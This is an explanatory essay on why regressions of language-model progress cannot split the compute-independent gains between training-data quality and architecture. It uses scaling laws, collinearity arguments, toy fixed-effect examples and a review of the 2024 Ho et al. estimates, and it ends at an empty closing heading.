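# Why regressions of AI progress cannot separate better training data from better architecture

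## What a progress regression measures and what its date term contains

A progress regression is a statistical model that estimates how much language models improve over time for reasons other than extra computing power. A researcher collects many published models, records how well each one predicts text, how much computation its training took and when it came out, then fits one equation to all of them. Newer models tend to beat older ones trained with the same amount of computation, and the part of the equation called the date term attributes this leftover improvement to the release date. Most of the literature calls this improvement "algorithmic progress". MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, described the standard study as finding that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving roughly every eight months "due to algorithmic improvements".

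The regression doesn't fully support that label. Between any two release dates, developers changed their network designs, training methods and training text, usually all at once, and the date term combines the effects of these changes.

Researchers use the word "dataset" for three things. The training corpus is the text a model learns from. The benchmark is the fixed text or test that researchers use to compare models. The sample is the set of models in the regression, with one row per model or evaluation.

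### Loss, perplexity and compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its cross-entropy loss, L, is the average over a text of the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e^L, and lower values of either measure mean better predictions. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, and its loss is ln 20, or about 3.0.

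The size of a training run depends on the number of parameters, N (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and the number of training tokens, D. Training compute, C, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), is about 6ND. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition, and the pass that then corrects the parameters takes about four more. By this formula, Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

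### The scaling law

Chinchilla came out of a study of how loss depends on these quantities. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers (the architecture behind most current language models) at many combinations of N and D, and fitted this equation:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the added loss from using a finite network, and it shrinks as the network grows. B/D^β is the added loss from training on a finite amount of text.

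The published constants were inaccurate because the fitting software had stopped too early. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a figure and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With their unrounded values, the predicted loss for a model of Chinchilla's size is 1.974. E accounts for 1.817 of that, and the two penalties make up the remaining 0.157 in nearly equal parts. A developer could therefore lower the loss by at most 0.157 by using a larger network or more tokens of the same text.

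The constants describe one corpus and one family of networks. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of the work on a different web corpus and on computer code, and the best way to split compute between N and D hardly changed. But a stable split gives no reason to think that E, A and B also stay the same when the text changes.

Even under good conditions, the data only loosely constrain the curve. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four series of training runs from the literature and looked for curves that fit each series at least as well as the standard procedure's curve. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, those curves gave estimates of the compute needed for a target loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. A progress regression fits the same kind of equation to much messier data, from models built by many developers over many years.

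### From release dates to a compute multiplier

The step from a scaling law to a progress regression is short. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, gathered more than 200 evaluations of models published between 2012 and 2023. Their benchmarks were WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both made from Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older collection drawn largely from newspapers. They then let parameters and tokens gain in value with time:

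N_eff = N · exp(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D · exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the release date in years and Y₀ a reference year. N_eff and D_eff are the "effective" parameters and tokens: the amounts that a developer in the reference year would have needed for the same result. Putting them into the scaling law in place of N and D gives

L = E + (A/N^α) · exp(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · exp(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

where α_year = α·α′ and β_year = β·β′. The two exponentials are the date term. If N and D stay fixed while Y advances, the predicted loss falls. (In their preferred version the researchers dropped E, which their sample estimated poorly, and gave each benchmark its own A and B.)

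Effective data doubles every ln 2/β′ years, and effective parameters double every ln 2/α′ years. Because compute is proportional to N times D, the two growth rates add. For example, if effective parameters double every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute doubles every 8 months, since 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8. The compute needed for a fixed loss therefore halves every 8 months, or 1.5 times a year, so it falls by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, each year.

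That factor is the compute multiplier, also called the compute-equivalent gain. An improvement that halves the compute needed for a given loss has a multiplier of 2. Effective compute is physical compute times the multiplier. When the multiplier grows 2.8-fold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP reaches the same loss as a run of 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP with the previous year's methods and text.

A single multiplier assumes that small and large runs benefit equally, but there is evidence that they don't. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, the recurrent network it displaced. In one comparison, discussed in an Epoch AI essay on software progress, the transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. So a regression that reports one rate for all models averages over scales, and its date term can include some of the effect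 of growth in compute.

Loss isn't the only possible yardstick. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, merged scores from 38 benchmarks into one capability number for each model and related it to training compute F by

capability = k · log F + b

Here b takes the place of the date term. If b rises by Δb over a year, the yearly multiplier is exp(Δb/k). The researchers estimated k within families of Llama models, Meta's open series, reasoning that each family shares its algorithms and data. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of compute, but it leaves the effects of algorithms and data combined in b. b also includes any gain from splitting the same compute better between parameters and tokens, because the equation uses only total compute.

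### What a token count leaves out

D is a count. A trillion tokens of spam and a trillion tokens of textbooks enter the regression as the same number.

Suppose a developer replaces its corpus with another of equal size, filtered so well that the model learns as much from each token as it did from two of the old ones. The data penalty falls from B/D^β to B/(2D)^β. In the regression, N and D are unchanged and only the date is later, so the fit can match the lower loss only through the date term. If every developer made a swap like this once a year, the value of a token would double every 12 months, as in the worked example above, without anyone inventing a new algorithm.

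Ho and colleagues (2024) list among their limitations that the savings they measure reflect better data as well as better algorithms, and that their model cannot separate the two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists compute, algorithms and data as three separate inputs to progress and adds that both the amount and the quality of data matter, but a progress regression accounts only for the amount.

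The date term can also include a smaller effect of the same sort, from repeated passes over the training data. Hoffmann and colleagues define D as tokens seen in training, so a second pass over the same text counts again. The 2024 regression uses the size of the corpus, which stays the same however many passes the model makes. If later developers made more passes, the regression attributed the benefit to the date. The researchers reran their analysis with D defined as tokens seen and got broadly consistent results, though with wide intervals.

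### What else ends up in the date term

The date term includes architecture, which is what most people have in mind when they hear "algorithmic progress". It also covers the training recipe (the optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size and so on), which can matter a good deal. Hoffmann and colleagues found that planning the learning-rate schedule for a run more than 25% longer than the actual one clearly worsened the result. A developer who learns to avoid that mistake gets a lower loss from the same N and D.

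The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, is a harder case. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which switching an LSTM from whole words to word pieces cut perplexity by about 30%, with the network otherwise unchanged. By their estimate, a year of progress cuts perplexity by around 10%, so this switch alone would look like more than three years of progress. They reply, reasonably, that most models in the sample use vocabularies of similar size within each benchmark, and that adding a term for vocabulary size barely changed their result.

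Context length, the amount of preceding text a model can use for each prediction, seems to have a bigger effect. They roughly calculate that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10 to 60% of the reduction from all measured algorithmic progress. Whether this counts as contamination is debatable, since handling long contexts efficiently took algorithmic work.

The date term also includes changes in evaluation practice. In one case, undoing some formatting quirks in WikiText-103 before testing improved perplexity by about 10%. By contrast, evaluators of large models moved the test window in longer steps to save computation, which leaves many tokens with less context and can raise perplexity by a similar amount. Ho and colleagues argue that such changes are too small to account for a 10% gain every year, and that seems right, because fixing a quirk once cannot produce a steady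 trend.

### Why the benchmark text matters

Loss is comparable only between models tested on the same text, because some text is easier to predict. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) tested the largest GPT-3 model on 22 kinds of writing. They measured loss in bits per byte, which is the total loss divided by the text's length in bytes, to remove differences between tokenizers. GPT-3 scored 0.53 on background sections of patents and 2.02 on generated mathematics problems. The gap mostly reflects how the two kinds of text differ and how familiar GPT-3 was with each. A progress regression therefore needs a common benchmark and cannot use losses that developers measured on their own training text.

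A common benchmark favors training corpora that resemble it. Gao and colleagues trained identical networks of 1.3 billion parameters on three corpora, each cut to about 40 gigabytes with passages that overlapped with the tests removed, so only the text differed.

| Training corpus | WikiText perplexity | Bits per byte on the Pile's test text |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile (22 sources, including Wikipedia) | 5.59 | 0.94 |
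| CC-100, English part (filtered web pages) | 8.27 | 1.33 |
| Raw Common Crawl (unfiltered web pages) | 11.75 | 1.13 |

At 10% a year, the drop from 8.27 to 5.59 equals almost four years of measured progress, and the drop from 11.75 to 5.59 equals about seven, even though architecture and recipe contributed nothing to either.

These gaps reflect both a corpus's quality and its similarity to the benchmark. CC-100 consists of web pages filtered with a language model trained on Wikipedia, with text removed if the model predicted it too poorly or too well. On WikiText, which is drawn from Wikipedia, models trained on CC-100 comfortably outperform models trained on raw web text, but they do worse on the Pile's broader mix. Perplexity on a single benchmark doesn't show how much of a gap comes from quality and how much from similarity.

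The resemblance between training data and benchmark also did not grow steadily over the years. Many of the earliest models in the 2024 sample trained only on the benchmark's own training portion, the closest possible match. Later models trained on general web text, some of it without Wikipedia (GPT-2 is the standard example), and later corpora included Wikipedia again. Ho and colleagues call the direction of the effect ambiguous and expect it to be minor in their sample. The direction is unclear, but the numbers in the table give reason to doubt that the effect is minor.

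Informed people disagree widely about how much of the date term is data. The essay from Epoch AI suggests that "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer and that most of it might be better data, although its author isn't convinced that the numbers add up. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of its measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the move from LSTMs to transformers, but its experiments largely leave out improvements in data. The regressions can't resolve the disagreement because corpus and model changed together.

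## Why the separate effects cannot be recovered

A regression can't separate the effects of training corpora and architectures when the two improve together, even if it replaces the date term with a term for each. The problem is algebraic, so a better fitting procedure can't fix it.

### Two trends and one coefficient

The argument is easiest to follow in logarithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, rewrote a simplified version of Ho and colleagues' equation this way to study a different flaw, the bias that arises when developers choose their compute in light of how good their algorithms are. A similar equation with total compute and a separate term for each kind of quality is

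ln L = c − b·ln C − θ_Q·Q − θ_A·A + ε

Here c is a constant, Q is corpus quality, and A is architecture quality, which for now includes the training recipe. The two θ coefficients give the fall in ln L per unit of quality, and ε is noise.

Suppose both qualities rise steadily, so that Q = q·t and A = a·t, where t is the number of years since some reference date. Substituting gives

ln L = c − b·ln C − (θ_Q·q + θ_A·a)·t + ε

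The date now has a single coefficient, g = θ_Q·q + θ_A·a, and the regression estimates only that sum. If g is 0.05 a year, corpora might account for all of it, or architectures might. Corpora might also contribute 0.07 while architectures get worse by 0.02. All of these splits predict the same loss for every model in the sample. The yearly compute multiplier, exp(g/b), also depends only on the sum, so a progress regression can estimate it well and still provide no information about how much comes from data and how much from architecture.

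Even when progress is uneven, Q and A remain proportional if corpora and architectures speed up and slow down together, so a regression still can't separate their effects. Separating them requires periods when Q and A did not change in proportion, such as a year in which architectures improved and corpora did not. Researchers have to measure Q and A to use those periods, because release dates don't show when they occurred.

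Sociologists have faced an exact version of this problem for decades. They want to separate the effects of a person's age, the calendar year (the "period") and the year of birth (the "cohort"), but birth year is always calendar year minus age. Matsumoto (2023) shows in *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* that adding any number s to the slopes of the age and cohort effects and subtracting s from the slope of the period effect doesn't change the fit. A population in which only age matters can produce the same data as one in which age has no effect, the period effect rises and the cohort effect falls.

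### When the trends nearly coincide

In practice, improvements in corpora and architectures would not be perfectly correlated. If a researcher had a good measure of each, the regression would return two separate estimates, though they might be imprecise.

The variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), is the standard measure of how much correlation among explanatory variables increases the variance of an estimate. Here R² is the share of the variation in one explanatory variable that the others predict. If architecture is the only other variable that matters, R² is the square of its correlation with corpus quality. At a correlation of 0.95, R² is about 0.90 and the factor is about 10. The variance of each estimate is then about ten times what it would be if corpus quality and architecture varied independently, and the standard error is about three times as large. Because variance is inversely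 proportional to sample size, the researcher needs about ten times as many models to get the same precision.

Ho and colleagues had 231 usable models. For each correlation, the last column below gives the number of models that would separate the two effects just as precisely if corpora and architectures were unrelated.

| Correlation between corpus and architecture quality | Variance inflation factor | Standard errors multiplied by | Equivalent number of independent models |
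|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 83 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 3.2 | 23 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 7.1 | 5 |
| 1.00 | infinite | no estimate exists | 0 |

These figures are optimistic, because a real regression also includes compute and perhaps the date, and the variances of the estimates increase as more variables enter (*Linear Model and Extensions*, 2024). Ho and colleagues write that even compute is hard to separate from the date term in their sample, because developers introduced larger training runs and better algorithms at the same time.

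The regression can estimate the sum of the two effects much more precisely than either effect alone. If the corpus and architecture scores have the same spread and a correlation of 0.95, the variance of the estimated sum is one-tenth of the variance of either estimated effect. The errors nearly cancel in the sum, because a sample that leads the regression to overestimate the effect of corpora also leads it to underestimate the effect of architectures by almost as much. A narrow confidence interval on overall progress therefore does not show that the split between the two is reliable.

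Errors in the scores make the problem worse. At a correlation of 0.95, only about a tenth of the variation in corpus quality is independent of architecture, and the regression relies on that tenth to estimate the effect of corpora. If random scoring errors add an equal amount of variation, the estimated effect falls to about half its true value, and the regression attributes most of the missing half to architecture. A larger sample doesn't fix this, because the estimates converge on the wrong values. Even that level of accuracy in scoring corpora would be hard to achieve, and I know of no reason to expect errors in the architecture score to offset the bias.

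### A toy example with three models

As an example of the exact case, suppose developers release three models, in 2019, 2022 and 2025, all trained with the same compute. Each has a new corpus and a new architecture. Compared with the 2019 model, ln L is 0.10 lower for the 2022 model and 0.20 lower for the 2025 model. A reduction of 0.20 in ln L lowers the loss by about 18%, which would reduce a perplexity of 20 to about 12.

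This time the researcher has no quality scores and gives each corpus and each architecture its own constant, which statisticians call a fixed effect. The 2019 corpus and architecture are the baseline. In the table, a 1 means that the model uses the corpus or architecture in that column.

| Model | Constant | 2022 corpus | 2025 corpus | 2022 architecture | 2025 architecture | Years since 2019 | Gain |
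|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.10 |
| 2025 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0.20 |

The regression has six coefficients to estimate, one for each column between the model's name and its gain. But each architecture column is a copy of a corpus column, and the date column is three times the 2022 corpus column plus six times the 2025 corpus column. This leaves only three linearly independent columns, so the table has rank three.

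The regression fits perfectly when all progress is attributed to data, with corpus effects of 0.10 and 0.20 and everything else set to zero. It fits just as well when those two effects are assigned to the architectures instead, or when there are no corpus or architecture effects and the date coefficient is 0.033 a year.

Suppose someone trains the 2025 architecture on the 2019 corpus, again with the same compute, and gets a gain of 0.06. This hybrid differs from the 2025 model only in its corpus, so the newer corpus accounts for the remaining 0.14. If the effects add, the architecture contributes 0.06 and the data contributes 0.14. The 0.06 also includes anything else that came with the 2025 architecture, such as a better training recipe. The hybrid doesn't separate the effects for 2022, because the 2022 corpus and architecture still appear only together.

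The compute multipliers depend heavily on the split. If b = 0.05, for example, the full gain of 0.20 is equivalent to a 55-fold increase in compute, the product of factors of about 16 from data and 3.3 from architecture.

One hybrid can't show whether the effects really add, since the additive model fits it exactly. A test requires the opposite hybrid, the 2019 architecture on the 2025 corpus. If the effects add, its gain should be 0.14. Suppose it turns out to be 0.17:

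| | 2019 corpus | 2025 corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 architecture | 0 | 0.17 |
| 2025 architecture | 0.06 | 0.20 |

The new corpus helps the old architecture more than the new one, perhaps because the new architecture already handles messy text better. Data's share now depends on the order of the changes. The corpus accounts for 0.17 of the 0.20 (85%) if it changes first, but only 0.14 (70%) if the architecture changes first. With b = 0.05, the multiplier for data is about 30 in the first case and 16 in the second.

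Both shares are correct, but they measure different things. The 85% measures what a developer in 2019 would have gained from the 2025 corpus, and the 70% measures what a developer in 2025 would have lost by keeping the 2019 corpus. Quoting a single percentage for data means choosing one of these shares or averaging them.

### Which effects can be compared

Labor economists face the same problem with wages. A firm may have a high average wage because it pays everyone well, or because it employs people who would earn a lot anywhere. In 1999, John Abowd, Francis Kramarz and David Margolis proposed a model that separates the two explanations. Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2026), in *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects*, give its core as

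log wage = α_i + ψ_j + noise

where α_i belongs to worker i and ψ_j belongs to firm j. (The full model also accounts for measured characteristics such as experience.) Workers who change jobs make the separation possible. If someone moves from firm 1 to firm 2, α_i stays the same, so the change in the wage estimates ψ_2 − ψ_1.

For language models, corpora correspond to workers and architectures to firms, so a corpus that developers use with two architectures is like a worker who changes jobs. Bonhomme and colleagues describe a firm that no worker joins or leaves during the period of study. No analysis of its wages can show whether the firm pays well or its workers are good. Likewise, if a model has a corpus and an architecture that no other model uses, no analysis of its performance can show how much each contributes.

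An economist can compare wages at firms 1 and 2 even if nobody moves between them, as long as some people have worked at both 1 and 3 and others at both 2 and 3. The economist takes the wage difference between firms 1 and 3 for the first group and subtracts the difference between firms 2 and 3 for the second. Similarly, two architectures with no corpus in common can be compared if a third architecture shares a corpus with each.

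In general, effects are comparable only within a connected set. Abowd, Creecy and Kramarz (2002), in *Computing Person and Firm Effects Using Linked Longitudinal Employer-Employee Data*, give a simple procedure for finding these sets. It starts with one firm and adds everyone who worked there. It then adds every other firm where those people worked, then everyone who worked at those firms, and continues until nothing new appears. Any firm left over starts a new set.

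They also prove that with N workers, J firms and G connected sets, exactly N + J − G effects can be estimated, including the average level of each set. In the toy example, three corpora and three architectures form three separate pairs, so the count is 3 + 3 − 3 = 3, which is the rank of the table. The first hybrid joins the 2019 and 2025 pairs, leaving two sets and four estimable effects. The second hybrid doesn't join any more sets, so the count stays at four and the extra model can be used to test whether the effects are additive.

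Wage records contain many links. In the French data that Abowd and colleagues analyzed, the largest connected set held about 975,000 of 1.17 million workers and 335,000 of 521,000 firms. In data from Washington State, it held almost 99% of the workers. But if every language model in a sample has its own corpus and its own architecture, M models form M separate sets. The number of estimable effects is then M corpora plus M architectures minus M sets, which equals M. The regression can therefore estimate only each model's total gain, which the researcher already had.

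Even a connected set may not give good estimates. When only a few workers link two firms, the estimated difference between them depends heavily on chance events in those few careers. An error that makes a firm look too generous also makes its workers look less able than they are. As a result, uncorrected estimates tend to exaggerate the variation between firms and understate how often high-wage workers are at high-paying firms. In data from five countries, Bonhomme and colleagues found that differences between firms appeared to explain 12 to 24% of the variance in wages before correction and 5 to 17% after. The part of the variance due to the matching of workers and firms was negative in three of the five countries before correction and positive in all five after.

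A sample of language models that depended on one or two hybrids would have the same weakness. If a hybrid had an unlucky training run, the error would affect every comparison that relied on that hybrid, making one side look better and the other worse.

The wage model also assumes that effects add, the assumption that failed in the toy example. Bonhomme and colleagues cite Swedish evidence that adding the effects is a reasonable approximation for wages, but they also cite studies in which the same firms had different effects on men's and women's pay. We can't assume that the approximation holds for corpora and architectures.

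The wage model allows good workers to gather at good firms, so it could also handle developers who pair their best corpora with their best architectures. But it also assumes that workers' moves do not depend on the chance part of their wages. Developers would violate the equivalent assumption if they published a hybrid only when its training run happened to go well.

### Why more models of the same kind don't help

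A larger sample helps separate the effects of data and architecture slowly when the two are nearly collinear, and not at all when they are exactly collinear. Suppose the toy sample had 30 models from each year, all using that year's corpus and architecture. The table would have 90 rows but still only three independent columns. The researcher would know the gains of 0.10 and 0.20 very precisely but still couldn't divide them between data and architecture.

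Accurate prediction doesn't separate the two effects either. Ho and colleagues chose among about 90 versions of their equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its result, and their preferred version had an R² of about 0.91 on the held-out models. This is a sensible way to choose an equation for measuring total progress. But an equation that credits all the progress to data and one that credits it all to architecture make the same prediction for any new model whose corpus and architecture are both up to date. The test can distinguish them only if the held-out models include hybrids, in which one is up to date and the other is older.

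### What ridge penalties add

Ridge regression always produces an answer, even when columns are exact copies of each other. It minimizes the squared errors plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. In the toy example without the date column, the "all data" and "all architecture" solutions each have a sum of squares of 0.10² + 0.20² = 0.05. Splitting each gain in half lowers the sum to 0.025. With a very small penalty, ridge therefore assigns half of each gain to data and half to architecture, whatever the true split.

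The even split is also unstable, because, as *Linear Model and Extensions* points out, ridge estimates depend on the units of the variables. Suppose corpus quality and architecture quality have scores that rise together from 0 to 1. Ridge splits the gain equally between them. If the researcher rescales the corpus score to run from 0 to 10, a much smaller coefficient produces the same effect and incurs a much smaller penalty, so ridge attributes 99% of the gain to data. Researchers usually standardize their variables to avoid this, which restores the even split but provides no evidence that it is correct.

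The number of categories also affects how ridge divides the gain. Suppose ten models share the 2025 architecture, each has its own corpus, and all ten have a gain of 0.20 over the 2019 model. The penalty then includes one architecture effect and ten corpus effects. As a result, ridge attributes ten-elevenths of the gain, or 91%, to architecture only because the sample contains more corpora than architectures.

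Matsumoto found a bias of this kind in simulations of 13 artificial populations with known age, period and cohort effects, drawing 1,000 observations from each. Each effect with a trend also had a small zigzag, which could help the methods identify where the trend belonged. Ridge came close to the true effects in only 4 of the 13 cases, the four in which birth cohort had no trend. The simulated data had 19 cohorts but only 10 age groups and 10 periods, so the penalty shrank the cohort trend the most. A method that penalizes jumps between neighboring groups came close in 10 of the 13 cases, but it also failed when the three trends canceled out.

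*Elliptical Insights* (2013) explains that adding the ridge penalty is equivalent to adding made-up observations in which the explanatory variables are uncorrelated and the outcome is always zero. These observations in effect stand in for the models the researcher lacks, in which corpus and architecture vary separately.

Random effects, which treat the separate constants as draws from a common distribution, have a similar problem. Luo and Hodges (2019), in *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models*, prove that treating one of the three effects this way amounts to forcing its linear trend to zero. The choice of which effect to treat as random therefore determines how the model divides the trend among the three effects.

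Assumptions used to separate the effects are legitimate if theory or outside evidence supports them. *Seemingly unrelated and fixed-effect panel regressions* (2020) calls information from outside the sample a natural remedy for collinearity, and *Methodological insights in Bayesian Age-Period-Cohort analysis* (2025) says that constraints should have a theoretical basis because they change the coefficients. If a controlled experiment showed that the 2025 corpus was worth 0.14, a researcher could fix that value in the regression and assign the remaining 0.06 to the model side. The accuracy of the split would then depend on the quality of the experiment and on whether its result holds for the models in the sample.

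Priors can also be used just to stabilize estimates. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied a similar regression to image classifiers and added weak priors centered on zero. Without them, the coefficients for the amount of data took unrealistic values in about 5% of resampled versions of their sample. This is a reasonable use of priors, but the estimates still depend on the prior wherever the sample contains little information.

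### What Shapley values add

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Erdil and Besiroglu use them because the share of an improvement credited to each factor depends on the order in which the factors change. The method calculates how much each factor adds in every possible order, then averages the results for each factor. With three factors, such as release date, data and compute, there are six orders.

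In the two-by-two table, better data and better architecture can be added in only two orders. Data contributes 0.17 in one order and 0.14 in the other, so its Shapley value is 0.155, or 77.5% of the gain. This is a fair convention for dividing the overlap, though it hides that data's contribution depends on the architecture.

The Shapley calculation needs a loss for every cell of the table, so if nobody has trained the hybrids, their losses have to come from the fitted regression. Under the "all data" fit, the 2019 architecture on the 2025 corpus has a predicted gain of 0.20, and the Shapley share of data is 100%. Under the "all architecture" fit, both are zero. Averaging over orders does not show which fit is right, because each fit gives the same share in every order.

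Published Shapley tables need careful reading for the same reason. Ho and colleagues divide the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2018 transformer into four parts: 40.8% for more parameters, 26.3% for more data, 3.7% for more efficient use of parameters and 29.2% for "data efficiency". The last figure comes from the growth in effective data, which includes gains from better algorithms as well as from better training text.

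## What the published regressions found

Published regressions broadly agree that the compute needed for a given result falls several-fold a year. They give little information about the cause because the best-known ones have no term for the quality of the training text. The most detailed is the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, whose numbers differ somewhat between the preprint and the revised conference paper.

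### The 2024 estimate

The researchers collected more than 400 models with scores on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 or Penn Treebank. Most scores came from about 200 papers, and the researchers tested 25 models themselves. Only about 60% of the models had the test perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training corpus size that the equation needs, which left 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Papers often report several versions of one system, which are hardly independent, so the main analysis used at most three models from each paper.

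The researchers used the bootstrap to measure uncertainty. They drew many random samples from the original one, allowing repeats, and refitted the equation to each. The spread of the estimates gave the confidence interval.

In the preprint's preferred equation, compute needs halve every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. For the conference version, Ho and colleagues rechecked their data, fixed some errors and got a median of 6.1 months. They also changed how they combined results from their roughly 90 versions of the equation. The preprint pooled the ten best performers, several of which could be the same equation with a slightly different penalty. The conference version took one fit from each type of equation, which better shows how much the choice of equation matters. The last column below converts the halving times into yearly compute multipliers.

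| Version | Median halving time (months) | 95% interval (months) | Yearly multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, preferred equation | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Preprint, ten best fits pooled | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 | 2.9 (1.6 to 256) |
| Conference paper, preferred equation | 6.1 | 2.4 to 14.8 | 3.9 (1.8 to 32) |
| Conference paper, equation types pooled | 7.5 | 0.9 to 24.6 | 3.0 (1.4 to about 10,000) |

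The researchers say they are skeptical of the fast end of their intervals, where compute needs fall by an implausible ten-thousand-fold in a year. The slow end is more informative. Even there, needs fall by almost 30% a year, so the sample does contain evidence of progress from something other than compute.

Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, reassessed the field in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI. His table gives the 2024 result as 3-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Those limits correspond to halving times of about 22 months and 2 months. The conference abstract gives that range as a 90% interval, so the 95% label is probably a mistake. Ho also reports that Parker Whitfill found a bug in the study's code, although fixing it changed the numbers only slightly.

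Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the estimated trend in algorithmic progress is equivalent to about 22,000 times more compute. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, and Ho and colleagues conclude that scaling mattered more than algorithms. They caution that no pair of models in their sample shows a gain anywhere near 22,000-fold. They also count a larger corpus as scaling and a better corpus as algorithmic progress, so their conclusion does not show how much data mattered.

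### Two efficiency terms that overlap

The equation has two yearly rates of improvement. One, α_year, is the rate at which the penalty for a finite network shrinks, and the other, β_year, is the rate for the penalty from finite data. In the preprint's preferred fit they are 0.004 and 0.036. To turn them into growth in effective compute, each has to be divided by its scaling exponent:

0.004/0.068 + 0.036/0.040 ≈ 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96 a year

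At a growth rate of 0.96 per year, effective compute doubles every ln 2/0.96 years, or 8.7 months, close to the bootstrap median of 8.4 months. If the two parts of that rate are read literally, effective data doubles every nine months and effective parameters only every twelve years.

The sample doesn't support that reading, because neither rate differs significantly from zero at the 5% level. The two rates are clearly negatively correlated across bootstrap samples, but their sum is much more stable and was positive in 95.2% of 1,000 samples. Collinearity produces this pattern, in which the total is measured fairly well but its parts are measured poorly.

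Small changes to the analysis move the split a long way.

| Fit | α_year (parameters) | β_year (data) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, preferred equation | 0.004 (−0.058 to 0.032) | 0.036 (−0.002 to 0.080) | 95% |
| Preprint, with a transformer term | −0.035 (−0.076 to 0.049) | 0.055 (−0.024 to 0.076) | 95% |
| Conference paper, preferred equation | −0.001 (−0.032 to 0.017) | 0.038 (0.017 to 0.082) | 90% |
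| Conference paper, repeat passes counted as new tokens | −0.090 (−0.101 to 0.011) | 0.070 (0.020 to 0.113) | 90% |

In the last row, developers appear to have become much worse at using parameters and much better at using data. Nothing obvious in the field's history would explain this. More likely, errors in the two estimated rates offset each other.

The cross-validation results show this more directly. The preferred equation, which allows progress in both the data and parameter terms, had a mean squared prediction error of 0.0486 on models left out of the fit. An equation that credits all progress to data efficiency had an error of 0.0487, and one that credits it all to parameter efficiency had an error of 0.0493. With no progress, the error rose to about 0.063. These errors are good evidence of progress, but they give almost no basis for choosing between data efficiency and parameter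 efficiency as its source.

The near-zero rate for parameters may partly reflect the fitting method. The study penalized the absolute size of the coefficients, which tends to assign the shared effect of two overlapping terms to one of them and push the other close to zero. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho notes that the large share for data efficiency is consistent with better data driving progress. He calls this weak evidence because small changes to the optimization setup sometimes made parameter efficiency the main source instead.

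Even a precise split between data efficiency and parameter efficiency wouldn't separate corpus from architecture. An architecture that learns more from each token raises data efficiency without any change in the text. A cleaner corpus might let a smaller network reach the same loss, which would register as parameter efficiency. Each term can therefore contain both causes, and Ho and colleagues leave separating them to future research.

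### The transformer estimate

The study directly estimates the effect of one architecture, the transformer. Ho and colleagues added a constant that multiplies the predicted loss of every transformer, then fitted it on 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks such as the LSTM. The fitted constant reduces predicted loss by 4.6%. Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, that reduction is equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.2, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

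That is about two years of progress at the estimated rate, or 20% of the total from 2014 to 2023 on a logarithmic scale. The conference version gives a multiplier of 9.6 and a share of 23%. Either way, roughly four-fifths of the measured progress is not attributed to any named innovation. It could come from better corpora, many small improvements to networks and training recipes, or the transformer itself, if the constant understates its advantage.

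The constant may well misstate the effect of the transformer architecture, because it absorbs every average difference between transformers and other models that size, token count and date don't account for. The transformers in the sample are newer, and newer models were more often trained on broad collections of text, so some of the 7.2 may come from the training data. Or the constant could understate the architecture's effect, because training on broad web text can hurt a model's score on a test made from Wikipedia. The study also didn't control for how much context each evaluation allowed, and transformers may benefit more than recurrent networks from long passages.

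Ho and colleagues removed the transformers from their sample to check whether progress continued at the same rate. The central estimate of the halving time barely moved, at 8.8 months, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means that compute needs were growing. The conference version's 90% interval, −11.7 to 8.0 months, also included negative values. With about half the sample gone, the regression could no longer establish that there had been any progress.

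### How much a changed corpus could matter

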